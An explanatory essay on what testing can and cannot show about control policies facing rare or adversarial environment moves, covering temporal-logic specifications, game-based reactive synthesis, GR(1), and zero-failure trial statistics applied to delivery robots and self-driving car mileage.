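# What sampled experience can and cannot show about a policy facing rare or adversarial environment moves

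## Policies, environment moves and kinds of guarantee

A policy is a rule that picks a system's next action from what has happened so far. Robots, network protocols and game-playing programs all follow policies in surroundings their designers do not control. People walk into corridors, networks lose messages, and other programs send requests at awkward moments. Engineers can check a policy in two broad ways before they rely on it. *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022), a set of lecture slides, contrasts simulation, where the engineer runs the system and checks what happens, with model checking, where the engineer builds a comprehensive model and checks all of its behaviours.

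Often nobody has a model good enough for model checking, and the only option is to run the system. Suppose a policy passes ten thousand trials without a failure. What we can conclude about situations that never came up in those trials depends on why they never came up and on how strong an assurance we want. We need some vocabulary to state either precisely.

### Moves, branches and models

*Near-Optimal Reactive Synthesis Incorporating Runtime Information* (Bharadwaj, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) describes a service robot that must repeatedly meet a person who wanders between rooms. The robot can recharge at a station and must never run out of battery. An environment move is anything the environment, another agent or chance does in response to the policy. Here the main environment move is the person's choice of the next room. The robot's policy, called a strategy in game theory, maps the whole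 history so far to an action, so its response to seeing the person in the kitchen may depend on where it saw them earlier.

A branch is one possible continuation of play, determined by the moves that lead into it. If the person can pick any of three rooms at each of ten steps, a single policy faces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches. A trajectory is one recorded run of states, actions and environment moves. Fifty trials give fifty trajectories, which cover at most fifty of those branches.

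Two kinds of model describe what the environment may do. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The support is the set of next states with a probability above zero, however small. In a reactive game, the system and environment take turns, and the system must meet its requirements whatever the environment does. Doyen and Guha (2026) combine the two in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, using graphs in which some positions belong to the system, some to the environment and some to chance. An MDP is the special case with no environment positions. The modeller decides whether to treat an event such as a jammed door as chance or as an opponent's choice.

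### Requirements in temporal logic

A specification is a formal statement of which trajectories are acceptable. Many researchers write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula starts from simple propositions that are true or false in each state, such as *crash* or *goal*. It combines them using "not", "and", "or" and operators that refer to time. Most of what follows needs only two of these operators. G ("always") means that a condition holds now and at every later step, and F ("eventually") means that it holds at least once, now or later. "Never crash" is therefore G ¬*crash*, and "eventually reach the goal" is F *goal*. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) express some classic control tasks this way. Balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, and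 getting an underpowered car up a hill is F *goal*.

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trajectory, while every log is finite. If the robot crashes at step 40, those 40 steps refute G ¬*crash* ("always not crash"), because no later step can undo the crash, but no crash-free run, however long, confirms the formula. One arrival at the goal confirms F *goal*, but no finite run refutes it, because a robot that has not yet reached the goal might still reach it on the next step. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) develops the theory of "definitive prefixes", the finite runs after which the verdict can no longer change. It uses a version of LTL with the verdicts true, false and undetermined, in which a log of ten thousand safe steps leaves G ¬*crash* undetermined.

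The two kinds of requirement are usually called safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one whose violations each happen at an identifiable point and cannot be undone by any continuation of the run. A liveness property is one that every partial run can be continued to satisfy. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The service robot's mission is easy to split this way, since "the battery is never empty" is a safety property and "the robot meets the person again and again" is a liveness property. No finite log can confirm or refute the liveness property.

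This argument about F *goal* assumes that we have only logs. Someone who also has a model may know that the robot has fallen into a pit with no way out, and can then conclude that it will never reach the goal. Logs are also enough when the requirement has a deadline, because the first 100 steps show whether the robot met the requirement "reach the goal within 100 steps". Practical test suites tend to use requirements of this sort.

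### Four strengths of guarantee

A specification determines whether a single trajectory is acceptable. A guarantee is a claim about all the branches a policy may follow, and it can be stronger or weaker. Doyen and Guha give the example of a sender that must deliver a message over a network that loses each transmission with a fixed probability *p*. The specification is F *delivered*.

Suppose the sender repeats the message until it arrives. If each attempt is lost independently with probability *p*, the chance that the message is still missing after *k* attempts is *p*ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so delivery happens with probability one. This is an *almost-sure* guarantee. A *sure* guarantee is a worst-case guarantee, which requires every branch in the model to satisfy the specification, whatever allowed moves the environment makes. Resending does not achieve this, because the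 model contains a branch, with probability zero, on which the network loses every transmission. For a sure guarantee, the sender would need another resource, such as a slow cable that never drops a message.

Real senders stop resending at some point. With *p* = 0.1 and a limit of three attempts, the message fails to arrive with probability 0.001. The policy then meets its specification *with probability at least 1−ε*, where ε = 0.001. Unlike the stronger sure and almost-sure guarantees, this one depends on the actual value of *p*. Resending without limit, for example, works almost surely for any *p* below one. Doyen and Guha note that whether a sure or almost-sure strategy exists in their games depends only on the support, meaning which transitions are possible.

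So far *p* was given. Suppose instead that an engineer sends 1,000 test messages and loses 100 of them. A standard calculation then gives 95% confidence that *p* is at most 0.12, in which case three attempts all fail with probability at most 0.0017. The engineer can therefore claim, *with confidence 1−δ* (here 95%), that the policy will deliver a future message with probability at least 0.998. The confidence level describes the test procedure, and means that at least 95 out of 100 such tests would give a true bound. This statistical guarantee holds under a stated distribution. If the network behaves differently at night than it did during the test, the guarantee does not cover the night.

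Learning theory has a similar guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). In the form that Yang and colleagues use, a learning algorithm must return, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The best possible value may itself be low. If no policy can deliver more than 60% of messages, a PAC learner may return one that delivers 59%.

The literature on games also includes a guarantee between the almost-sure guarantee and the guarantee at a single level 1−ε. Chatterjee and Piterman (2018), in *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, call a game limit-sure when, for every probability below one, some strategy wins with at least that probability. In MDPs and in games where the players take turns, this coincides with almost-sure winning for the usual specifications. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Stochastic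 ω-Regular Games*, point out that the two can differ when the players move simultaneously.

The message example uses an "eventually" goal because for "always not crash" the difference between sure and almost sure disappears, at least in models with finitely many moves at each step. A crash happens after finitely many steps. If some branch leads to a crash, each chance move on the way has positive probability, and the product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. So a policy that avoids crashes with probability one avoids them on every branch. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that for safety objectives sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide even in games where a team plays against an opponent. For crashes, the practical distinction is therefore between "cannot happen in the model" and "happens with some positive probability". Trials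 alone are a poor way to tell these apart when the probability is small.

### From Church's problem to reinforcement learning

The demand that a system meet its specification on every branch comes from circuit design. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed what is now called the synthesis problem, which is to find a circuit that satisfies a requirement given in a suitable logic, or determine that no such circuit exists (quoted in Thomas 2008, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Robert McNaughton was the first to treat this as an infinite game, and Büchi and Landweber solved it in that form in 1969. In each round the environment picks the inputs and then the system picks the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the requirement, so a winning strategy is a correct circuit. The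 solution was of little practical use at first, because translating the logic of the time into automata took too much computation.

Pnueli's temporal logic revived the problem in the 1980s. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recalls that the first attempts, by Wolper and Emerson around 1981, counted a specification as realizable if at least one behaviour satisfied it. Programs built on that basis work only if the environment happens to make helpful moves. Some specifications that pass this test are unworkable in practice, such as one that makes a grant now depend on a later request, because the program would have to foresee the request. In work of 1988 and 1989, Pnueli and Roni Rosner therefore required the specification to hold against all environments, including adversarial ones. The game formulation was already about twenty years old, though it is sometimes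 dated to these papers. Pnueli and Rosner applied it to LTL and showed that the worst-case complexity of synthesis is doubly exponential, a result that by Pnueli's account discouraged research for a long time.

From about 2014, researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by interacting with its environment, began to use LTL as a task language. According to Yang and colleagues, the motive is that a desired behaviour is hard to encode as a numerical reward but often easy to write as a formula. The practice is still spreading, judging by *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for agents that learn to carry out many LTL tasks. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) presents a learner that starts without knowing the environment's probabilities, plans with a range of candidate models and updates their weights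 as data come in. A cautious variant reduces violations during training, which is useful but falls far short of what Pnueli and Rosner demanded.

The formulas stayed the same in this move into machine learning, but the information available about the environment and the criterion of success changed. Church and his successors assumed a complete description of what the environment could do, while a reinforcement learner has only samples. In *SpecRLBench* (2026), another benchmark for such agents, the optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, whereas synthesis would require satisfying it on every branch.

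### The data gap and the objective gap

These changes correspond to two ways experience can fail to protect a policy. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) mentions both when it warns that the usual MDP approach gives no guarantee if the environment departs from its expected behaviour. The estimated probabilities may be wrong because the data are noisy or unreliable, or they may be right and an unlikely event happens anyway.

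We call the problem with the estimates the data gap. Suppose the person in the service robot's building is in room 1 with probability 0.7, in room 2 with probability 0.299 and in room 3 with probability 0.001. An engineer who watches 200 independent trials will probably never see the person in room 3. The engineer then has no data on how the robot performs in that case and cannot distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero. More trials narrow the gap, as long as the person keeps behaving the same way.

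The objective gap would remain even if the engineer knew all three probabilities exactly. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of minimising the expected time to find the person, which is the time to reach each room weighted by the probability that the person is there. Suppose policy A needs 100 seconds to reach room 3. Policy B reaches room 1 two seconds sooner than A, takes the same time as A to reach room 2, and needs 1,000 seconds to reach room 3. On average B saves 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 seconds and loses 0.001 × 900 = 0.9, so an engineer who minimises the average picks B. If the battery lasts 600 seconds and B's route passes no charging station, the robot runs out of power every time the person is in room 3. More data would not change the engineer's choice, because the average already includes the rare move, with a weight of only 0.001. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this outcome by optimising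 only among strategies that satisfy the mission for every behaviour of the environment.

Maximising the probability of satisfying a formula is a milder form of averaging. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability one scores higher than any policy that fails on a rare move. But PAC guarantees allow a learner to return a policy within ε of the best, and such a policy can ignore any set of branches whose total probability is below ε. The probabilities also come from one fixed model. A policy that satisfies its specification 99.9% of the time under that model would fail every time if a person trying to avoid the robot went to room 3 every day.

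Guarding against each move separately closes the objective gap but treats the environment as fully antagonistic. Brenguier and colleagues call this a "bold abstraction" of reality, because most environments have goals of their own and are not trying to defeat the system. The abstraction is sound, because a strategy that wins against an antagonist also wins against any other environment limited to the same moves. But it can be overcautious, or lead to the conclusion that no winning strategy exists when a good one would work against the real environment. Brenguier and colleagues therefore look for strategies that guarantee some minimum against any adversary and, subject to that, do well against the expected environment. Doyen and Guha study a related compromise in which a critical requirement must hold on every branch and a softer one with probability one. Both approaches still start from a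 list of the environment's possible moves, so they account for a rare move only if someone has included it.

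## How solving a game covers every environment move

If the list of possible environment moves is complete, an engineer can draw the game as a graph, with a node for each position and an arrow for each allowed move. The system moves at some positions and the environment moves at others. A few positions, such as a crash, are bad. In a safety game, the system wins if play never reaches a bad position, however long it continues. A short computation on the graph finds every position from which the system can win, and a policy that wins from those positions.

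### Working backwards from the crash

The computation starts with the bad positions and enlarges this losing set in rounds. An environment position joins the set if at least one of its moves leads into it, because the environment may pick that move. A system position joins only if all its moves lead into the set, because a single move that stays outside is enough for the system to escape. In symbols, with B₀ for the bad positions,

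Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {environment positions with some move into Bₖ} ∪ {system positions with every move into Bₖ}.

The computation stops when a round adds no positions. Every earlier round adds at least one, so a graph with *n* positions needs at most *n* rounds. The positions never added form the winning region.

No position in the winning region is bad. If the environment moves at a position there, none of its moves leads into the losing set, since otherwise the position would have been added to that set. If the system moves, at least one move stays outside the losing set, and the policy picks such a move. By induction, a play that starts in the winning region is still there after any number of steps. A crash would have to happen at some particular step, so the policy is safe on all infinite plays that start in the region. We can prove this without running any plays by checking each move in the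 graph once. The graph has finitely many moves even when the number of possible plays is infinite.

The policy also needs no memory, because the current position determines a safe move. Neider and Markgraf (2019), in *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, use the same induction to define a "winning set" by four conditions. The set must contain every starting position and no unsafe positions. At least one move from each system position in the set must stay in the set, and every move from each environment position in the set must too. Anyone can check these conditions without knowing how the set was found. A winning set may be smaller than the full winning region.

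If a position joined the losing set in round *k*, the environment can force a crash from it within *k* moves. From every other position, the system can stay safe forever. No policy can rule out a crash from a losing position, but a crash will not necessarily happen.

### A delivery robot

In this example, a robot starts at a depot, D. It can take a long route, L, which always brings it back to D, or a short route, S, which passes through a door. On the short route, the environment either leaves the door open, and the robot returns to D, or closes it, and the robot ends up at T. Every action the robot can take from T leads to W. At W, the environment either releases the robot, which then returns to D, or hits it, which is the crash, X. The specification is G ¬*crash* ("always not crash").

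| Round | Joins the losing set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | This is the crash |
| 1 | W | The environment can hit the robot |
| 2 | T | Every robot action leads to W |
| 3 | S | The environment can close the door |
| 4 | nothing | D still has L, and L leads only to D |

The winning region consists of D and L, and the safe policy is to always choose "long". A cruder rule, such as "avoid any position one move away from a crash", would exclude only W. That would not help a robot at T, which has nowhere else to go. The robot's last chance to protect itself is at the depot, four moves before the crash.

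The computation used no probabilities, so the losing set is the same whether the door closes once in ten years, closes every morning, or someone closes it on purpose. The drawback is that the robot takes the long route even in a building where the door has always been open.

### Richer goals and what they cost

A program can solve a safety game in time proportional to the size of the graph, because it handles each move once. For each system position, it counts the moves that lead into the losing set, and it adds the position to that set when the count equals the position's total number of moves. From the environment's side, a safety game is a reachability game, in which a player tries to force play into a target. Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Games on Graphs*, calls the linear-time algorithm for reachability games the most fundamental result in the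 book.

Recurring goals, such as the service robot's repeated meetings with a person, take more computation. The program first finds all positions from which the robot can force one meeting. The robot loses from every other position, and from any position where the environment can force play into one of those. The program deletes all these losing positions and repeats the search on the smaller graph until a pass deletes nothing. Each pass takes linear time and all but the last remove at least one position, so the total time grows at worst with the number of positions times the number of arrows.

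A general LTL formula is harder to handle because what it requires now can depend on earlier moves. Under "every request eventually gets a grant", for example, the system must still give a grant only if an earlier request is open. The classical method therefore translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads the play step by step and records what the formula still requires. The automaton's states then serve as positions of the game. Finkbeiner describes this translation as doubly exponential, and it accounts for the complexity that Pnueli and Rosner found. As an example of such growth, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 for *n* = 2, 65,536 for *n* = 4 and about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5.

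Better programming cannot avoid this computation in the worst case. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) notes that deciding whether any implementation of an LTL formula exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time. Finkbeiner recounts Pnueli and Rosner's discovery that when the system consists of several processes, each with its own inputs, no algorithm solves the problem in general, even for two independent processes.

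Many practical specifications avoid the worst case because they have a simpler form. The best-known fragment is GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its core is an implication between things that happen infinitely often:

(GF *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *p*ₘ) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *q*ₙ).

GF *p* ("always eventually *p*") means that *p* holds infinitely often. The *p*s are assumptions about the environment and the *q*s are guarantees the system must provide. A full GR(1) specification also has conditions on the starting state and rules for single steps. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, solve such a game in a number of steps proportional to *nmN*², where *N* is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. The resulting policy has two modes. In one, it steers play to a state where *q*₁ holds, then *q*₂, and so on up to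 *q*ₙ and back to *q*₁. In the other, it keeps play forever among states where some *p*ᵢ is false, which breaks an assumption and so makes the implication true.

Bloem and colleagues tried the method on an industrial design, the arbiter that decides which of several devices, called masters, may use an on-chip bus called AMBA AHB. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times larger than a hand-written one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters. The guarantee covered every environment move, but the method would have been impractical for twenty masters.

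### Sets of states as formulas

A bound that is polynomial in the number of states can still be exponential in the number of variables. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) defines a state as an assignment of values to all the variables, so *k* yes-or-no variables give 2ᵏ states. Thirty variables give about a billion. With a few more components in the system, no program can build such a graph node by node.

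Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Timed Systems*, avoid listing states by representing sets of them as formulas. With thirty variables, the formula "the robot is in the corridor and the door is closed" mentions only two of them and stands for about 268 million states. Each round of the backward computation takes a formula for the current losing set and computes a formula for the states in which some environment input leaves the system with no response that avoids that set. This covers every environment move that the node-by-node version covers.

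Bloem and colleagues store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, graphs that save space by sharing the common parts of a Boolean function. The size of a diagram depends on the order of its variables, and their tool spent most of its time reordering variables to keep the diagrams small. The advantage of symbolic methods over enumeration depends on regularity in the problem, and Asarin and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case symbolic methods are as bad as enumeration.

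Formulas can also describe infinitely many states, but then the backward computation may never stop. If the environment can push a robot one metre closer to a cliff at every turn and the robot cannot resist, the losing set grows by one metre per round forever. Neider and Markgraf therefore guess a winning set and check the guess. In their example, a robot's position is a real number, and every position from zero upwards is safe. The system and the environment take turns moving the robot one unit left or right. The robot starts in the interval from 0 to 1, where the system is in control. A learning program proposes a set, and a "teacher" program checks it against the whole game and either accepts it or returns a counterexample. The learner first proposes the empty set, then all positions, then the interval from 0 to 1, then the interval from 0 to 2. The last of these fails because the environment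 can move the robot out of the interval to the right, for example from just below 2 to just below 3. The next proposal, the interval from 0 to 3, meets all four conditions for a winning set.

The learner received only a few examples here, but the guarantee is as strong as before because the teacher checks every move. *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, by Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, takes a similar approach to extending GR(1) to integers and real numbers. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about such data have a solution.

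### Moves the model leaves out

All these guarantees apply only to the graph, which may be wrong. Suppose the modeller forgot that a forklift on the long route can push the delivery robot to W. The real game then has an extra arrow from L to W. On the corrected graph, W joins the losing set in round 1, T and L in round 2, and S in round 3. The depot joins in round 4 because both its routes now lead into the set. The proof that "always long" is safe forever is valid for the original graph, but in the real building the environment can force a crash from the depot within four moves. Nothing in the computation could have revealed the missing arrow.

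Physical systems add another source of error because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that synthesis in a continuous space uses a discrete abstraction that preserves correctness. If the abstraction puts a robot 10 cm from a wall in the same cell as one 50 cm away, the modeller must ensure that every move listed for that cell works from both distances.

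The specification can be wrong too. Finkbeiner describes an arbiter for two clients that must answer every request with a grant and never give both clients a grant at once. A policy that ignores the requests and alternates grants between the clients satisfies this specification. If the engineer wanted grants only after requests, the specification should have included that requirement. Bloem and colleagues report that the help desk of ARM, the company behind the bus standard, quickly found errors in an early version of their formal specification. Bloem and colleagues also connected the finished arbiter to hand-written masters and clients to check whether they worked together. Ordinary trials therefore remain useful after synthesis for finding mistakes in the specification or the model.

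A modeller worried about forgetting environment moves can include ones that might not be possible. But each added move can shrink the winning region, never enlarge it, and enough of them can exclude the starting position.

### When no policy wins

A specification is unrealisable if no policy satisfies it against every allowed environment behaviour. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) describes a robot that shares a workspace with a human. The workspace has three lanes with charging stations, and the robot and the human take turns to move. The robot must keep out of the human's way, and to recharge it must stay at a station for two steps in a row. The human can always move into the robot's lane, which forces the robot to back out before it has finished recharging. A synthesis tool therefore reports that no controller satisfies the specification.

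The tool's answer is correct for the game it was given but of little help to someone who has to program the robot. Raju and colleagues note that an engineer would typically write a controller that recharges the robot as long as the human at least occasionally stays clear. The game rules out this controller because the human could constantly block the robot, which is the overcaution that Brenguier and colleagues warn of.

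The usual repair is to add environment assumptions, so that the system has to meet its guarantees only if the environment behaves as assumed. *Playing Against Opponents With Limited Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2020) gives the example of an elevator that can move only with its doors closed. It cannot be guaranteed to reach another floor if someone can block the doors forever, but the guarantee may become achievable if the doors are assumed to be clear again and again. The bus arbiter needs a similar assumption. A new transfer can start only when a "ready" signal is high, so a device that kept the signal low forever would lock the bus whatever the arbiter did. The bus standard forbids this, and Bloem and colleagues include the rule as the assumption GF *ready*.

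Assumptions are hard to word correctly. In the workspace example, the assumption must ensure that the robot gets two free steps at a station while it is there. Assuming only that each lane is free of the human again and again is too weak, because this also holds for a human who leaves a lane whenever the robot does and returns as soon as the robot enters. But if the assumption requires people to stay clear more than they really do, the guarantee won't cover the robot's actual workspace.

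When an assumption fails, a system built with the basic GR(1) method may behave arbitrarily, as Bloem and colleagues point out, because the implication no longer requires anything of it. A single forbidden input could therefore end all protection. Later algorithms are meant to produce reasonable behaviour after such failures, but the designer has to ask for it.

An implication also lets the system win by making the assumption false. Suppose engineers remove the hit from the delivery game, so that the short route is safe. They want the robot to pass through the open door again and again, and they assume that the environment opens the door again and again. A robot that always takes the long route satisfies this specification, because the environment never gets to open the door if the robot never comes to it, which makes the assumption false. This robot is following the second mode of the GR(1)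 policy. A better assumption would be "if the robot keeps coming to the door, the environment keeps opening it", but Bloem and colleagues note that GR(1) cannot express such conditions.

Brenguier and colleagues rule out such empty victories by considering both players' goals. One strategy dominates another if it wins against every opponent that the other beats, and against at least one more. Going to the door achieves the robot's goal whenever the environment cooperates, and avoiding it for ever never does, so avoidance is dominated. Their method looks for an undominated strategy that wins against all undominated strategies of the environment. For instance, if the human wants to reach a desk and blocking the robot for ever would prevent that, the robot can assume the human won't do so. But the method requires the environment's goal as an input, and a robot rarely has that information about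 the people around it.

Raju and colleagues instead limit how complicated the human's behaviour can be. They model the human as a finite-state machine with *k* memory states. To block the robot, the human needs one state for each lane it moves into and one more to come back. A human with three states can therefore block at most two of the three lanes, while a human with four can block them all. The robot has a winning policy against a three-state human. It goes through the possible machines one by one, acts as if the current candidate were the human, and moves on when the human does something that candidate would not do.

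In the ordinary game, the environment may change its behaviour at any moment, so the robot can watch the human for a thousand turns and learn nothing about the next one. If the human's memory is bounded, past moves are evidence about later ones, but the robot may have to take risks to find out which machine it faces. Raju and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard in the number of the human's states, which makes an efficient algorithm very unlikely. If the robot can always observe safely, without getting into a position from which it can no longer succeed, the problem is co-NP-complete. That is still hard in the worst case, but the solvers that engineers use for large logical formulas can tackle it. The bound remains an assumption, because nobody can count the memory states of a person in a workspace. A human with one more state than the designer allowed for can again keep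 the robot from charging.

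## What a record of trials without failure shows

An engineer without a reliable list of the environment's moves cannot solve the game, but can still run the policy and count failures. Suppose the delivery robot has made 10,000 trips on the short route without a crash. If every trip carries the same risk, simple algebra gives an upper limit on that risk. The limit is looser than many people would guess, and it applies only while the robot and its surroundings stay as they were in the test.

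### From clean trials to an upper limit

Let *p* be the probability that one trial fails. A trial may be a trip, a mile or an hour, as long as the engineer fixes the unit in advance. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds for another, these probabilities multiply. The chance that all *N* trials succeed is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*pN*).

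The approximation is good when *p* is small, and it depends only on *pN*, the expected number of failures. A policy that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a probability of about e⁻¹, or 0.37, of completing 10,000 trials without a failure.

In practice the engineer knows *N* and wants to know *p*. A clean record does not exclude any value of *p* below one, but large values make such a record unlikely. The usual 95% upper limit is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

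(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*.

After 100 clean trials the limit is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/*N* becomes 4.6, or ln(100). As with the test messages earlier, the 95% describes the procedure. The probability that *p* lies below 3/*N* also depends on how plausible the engineer found different values of *p* before the test.

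The same equation helps with planning a test. To see at least one failure with probability 1 − η, the engineer needs enough trials to bring the chance of a clean record down to η, which takes

*N* = ln(η)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ ln(1/η)/*p*.

With η = 0.05 this is about 3/*p*. A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to find.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the policy and the environment stay the same, both during the test and in later use. A large *N* is not evidence that any of these assumptions holds.

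### The delivery robot on the short route

Suppose the environment's moves in the delivery game are random. The door on the short route closes on one trip in 1,000, and the robot gets hit after one closure in 100, so *p* = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per trip.

If the true crash probability *p* is 0.00001 per trip, the chance of completing ten thousand trips without a crash is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90. That record supports only the claim that *p* is below about 0.0003, thirty times the true value. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, the engineer needs about 300,000 trips, which would take more than eight years at 100 trips a day.

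On about ten of the first 10,000 logged trips, the door closed and the robot ended up where it could no longer protect itself, but it came away unharmed. An engineer who reads the log closely may find this alarming. But these closures provide only ten trials of how often a hit follows. With no hits in ten trials, the exact 95% upper limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so the log is compatible with a hit after about a quarter of all closures.

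If a person decides when to close the door, there may be no fixed *p* to estimate. Someone who wants to wreck the robot can close the door and hit it on the first trip, or wait 10,000 trips and do it on the next one. Until then, the log would look just like one from a building where nobody means any harm.

The objective gap appears here too. Suppose the short route saves 1 unit of cost per trip and a crash costs 1,000. The expected cost of crashes is 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 per trip, so a learner that knows the probabilities and minimises average cost takes the short route, for an average net saving of 0.99 per trip. Over 300,000 trips it saves 300,000 units and loses about 3,000 in three crashes. The "always long" policy from the game gives up those savings to rule out a crash.

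A higher penalty for crashes would change the learner's choice only if it exceeded 100,000 units. If the learner has to estimate *p* from the log, the lack of data also matters. With a penalty of 10,000, the true expected loss from crashes is 0.1 per trip, and the short route is worth taking. But if *p* were at its upper limit of 0.0003, the expected loss would be 3 and the short route would not be worth taking, so ten thousand trips without a crash cannot settle which route has the lower average loss.

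### How the assumptions fail

Failures often come in clusters, which means the trials are not independent. Suppose building work keeps the door shut for a whole day at a time, on one day in 1,000. The average risk per trip is still 0.00001. But at 100 trips a day, 10,000 trips cover only 100 days, and the chance that they include a day of building work is about 10%. Had the door closed independently on each trip, the robot would almost certainly have met a closed door at least once. The 10,000 trips therefore provide only about 100 trials of whether the door is open. On a day of building work, the robot meets the closed door 100 times, and the chance of at least one crash that day is 63%.

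Retraining breaks the assumption of an unchanged policy, because the policy determines which branches the robot visits. If a robot has made 10,000 trips without failure on the long route and a new version switches to the short one, the engineer has no evidence from those trips about the door. Smaller changes can have a similar effect. A robot that learns to set off earlier may reach the door while the cleaners are working there. A repair also changes the policy, so an engineer who fixes a fault after a crash should restart the count from zero unless they can show that the old trials still apply.

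Choosing a policy for its clean record can also make the calculation wrong. Suppose an engineer tests 100 versions of a policy for 10,000 trips each, and every version has a 0.0004 probability of crashing per trip. About two of them will finish without a crash by luck. If the engineer keeps one of these and uses its clean record, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.0003 on the crash probability, which is below the true value. Running new trials of the chosen version avoids this error.

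Even when every assumption holds, a small risk per trip adds up over long use. At 100 trips a day, the delivery robot has a 31% chance of at least one crash in a year, and a fleet of ten such robots has a 97% chance. If *p* equals the limit of 3/*N*, the next *N* trials will include a failure with probability 95%, so a robot can complete a clean year of testing and still have a 95% chance of crashing the next year. To be 95% confident that the next *M* trials have at least a 95% chance of all succeeding, an engineer first needs about 58 × *M* clean trials. For one year of deliveries by one robot, that means about 58 years of testing.

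The environment may also change after release, sometimes because of the robot. People who learn that the robot always stops for them may start walking in front of it. More trials under the old conditions make the estimate for those conditions more precise but do not test the new ones.

### Counting miles on the road

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars on American roads, treating each mile as a trial. The human benchmark was the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

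The calculation is optimistic because it assumes a perfect record. If some failures occur, the fleet has to estimate a rate, and the relative error of a count of *x* failures is about 1.96/√*x* at 95% confidence. An error of 20% therefore requires about 96 failures, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock did the same sums for injuries and crashes, which are far more common:

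| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

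They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Much of the mileage has since come from cars already in service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the company's stated pace of more than 4 million miles a week, the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

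The results on injuries are strong. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Its cars had about three of the serious crashes, while the human benchmark predicts about 58. A difference of that size is very unlikely to be luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

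Outsiders can't do this calculation for other companies, because a failure rate requires the number of trials as well as the number of failures. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

Even Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, which it does not report separately. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one death about a fifth of the time, so even a count that low would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would be enough only if nobody had died.

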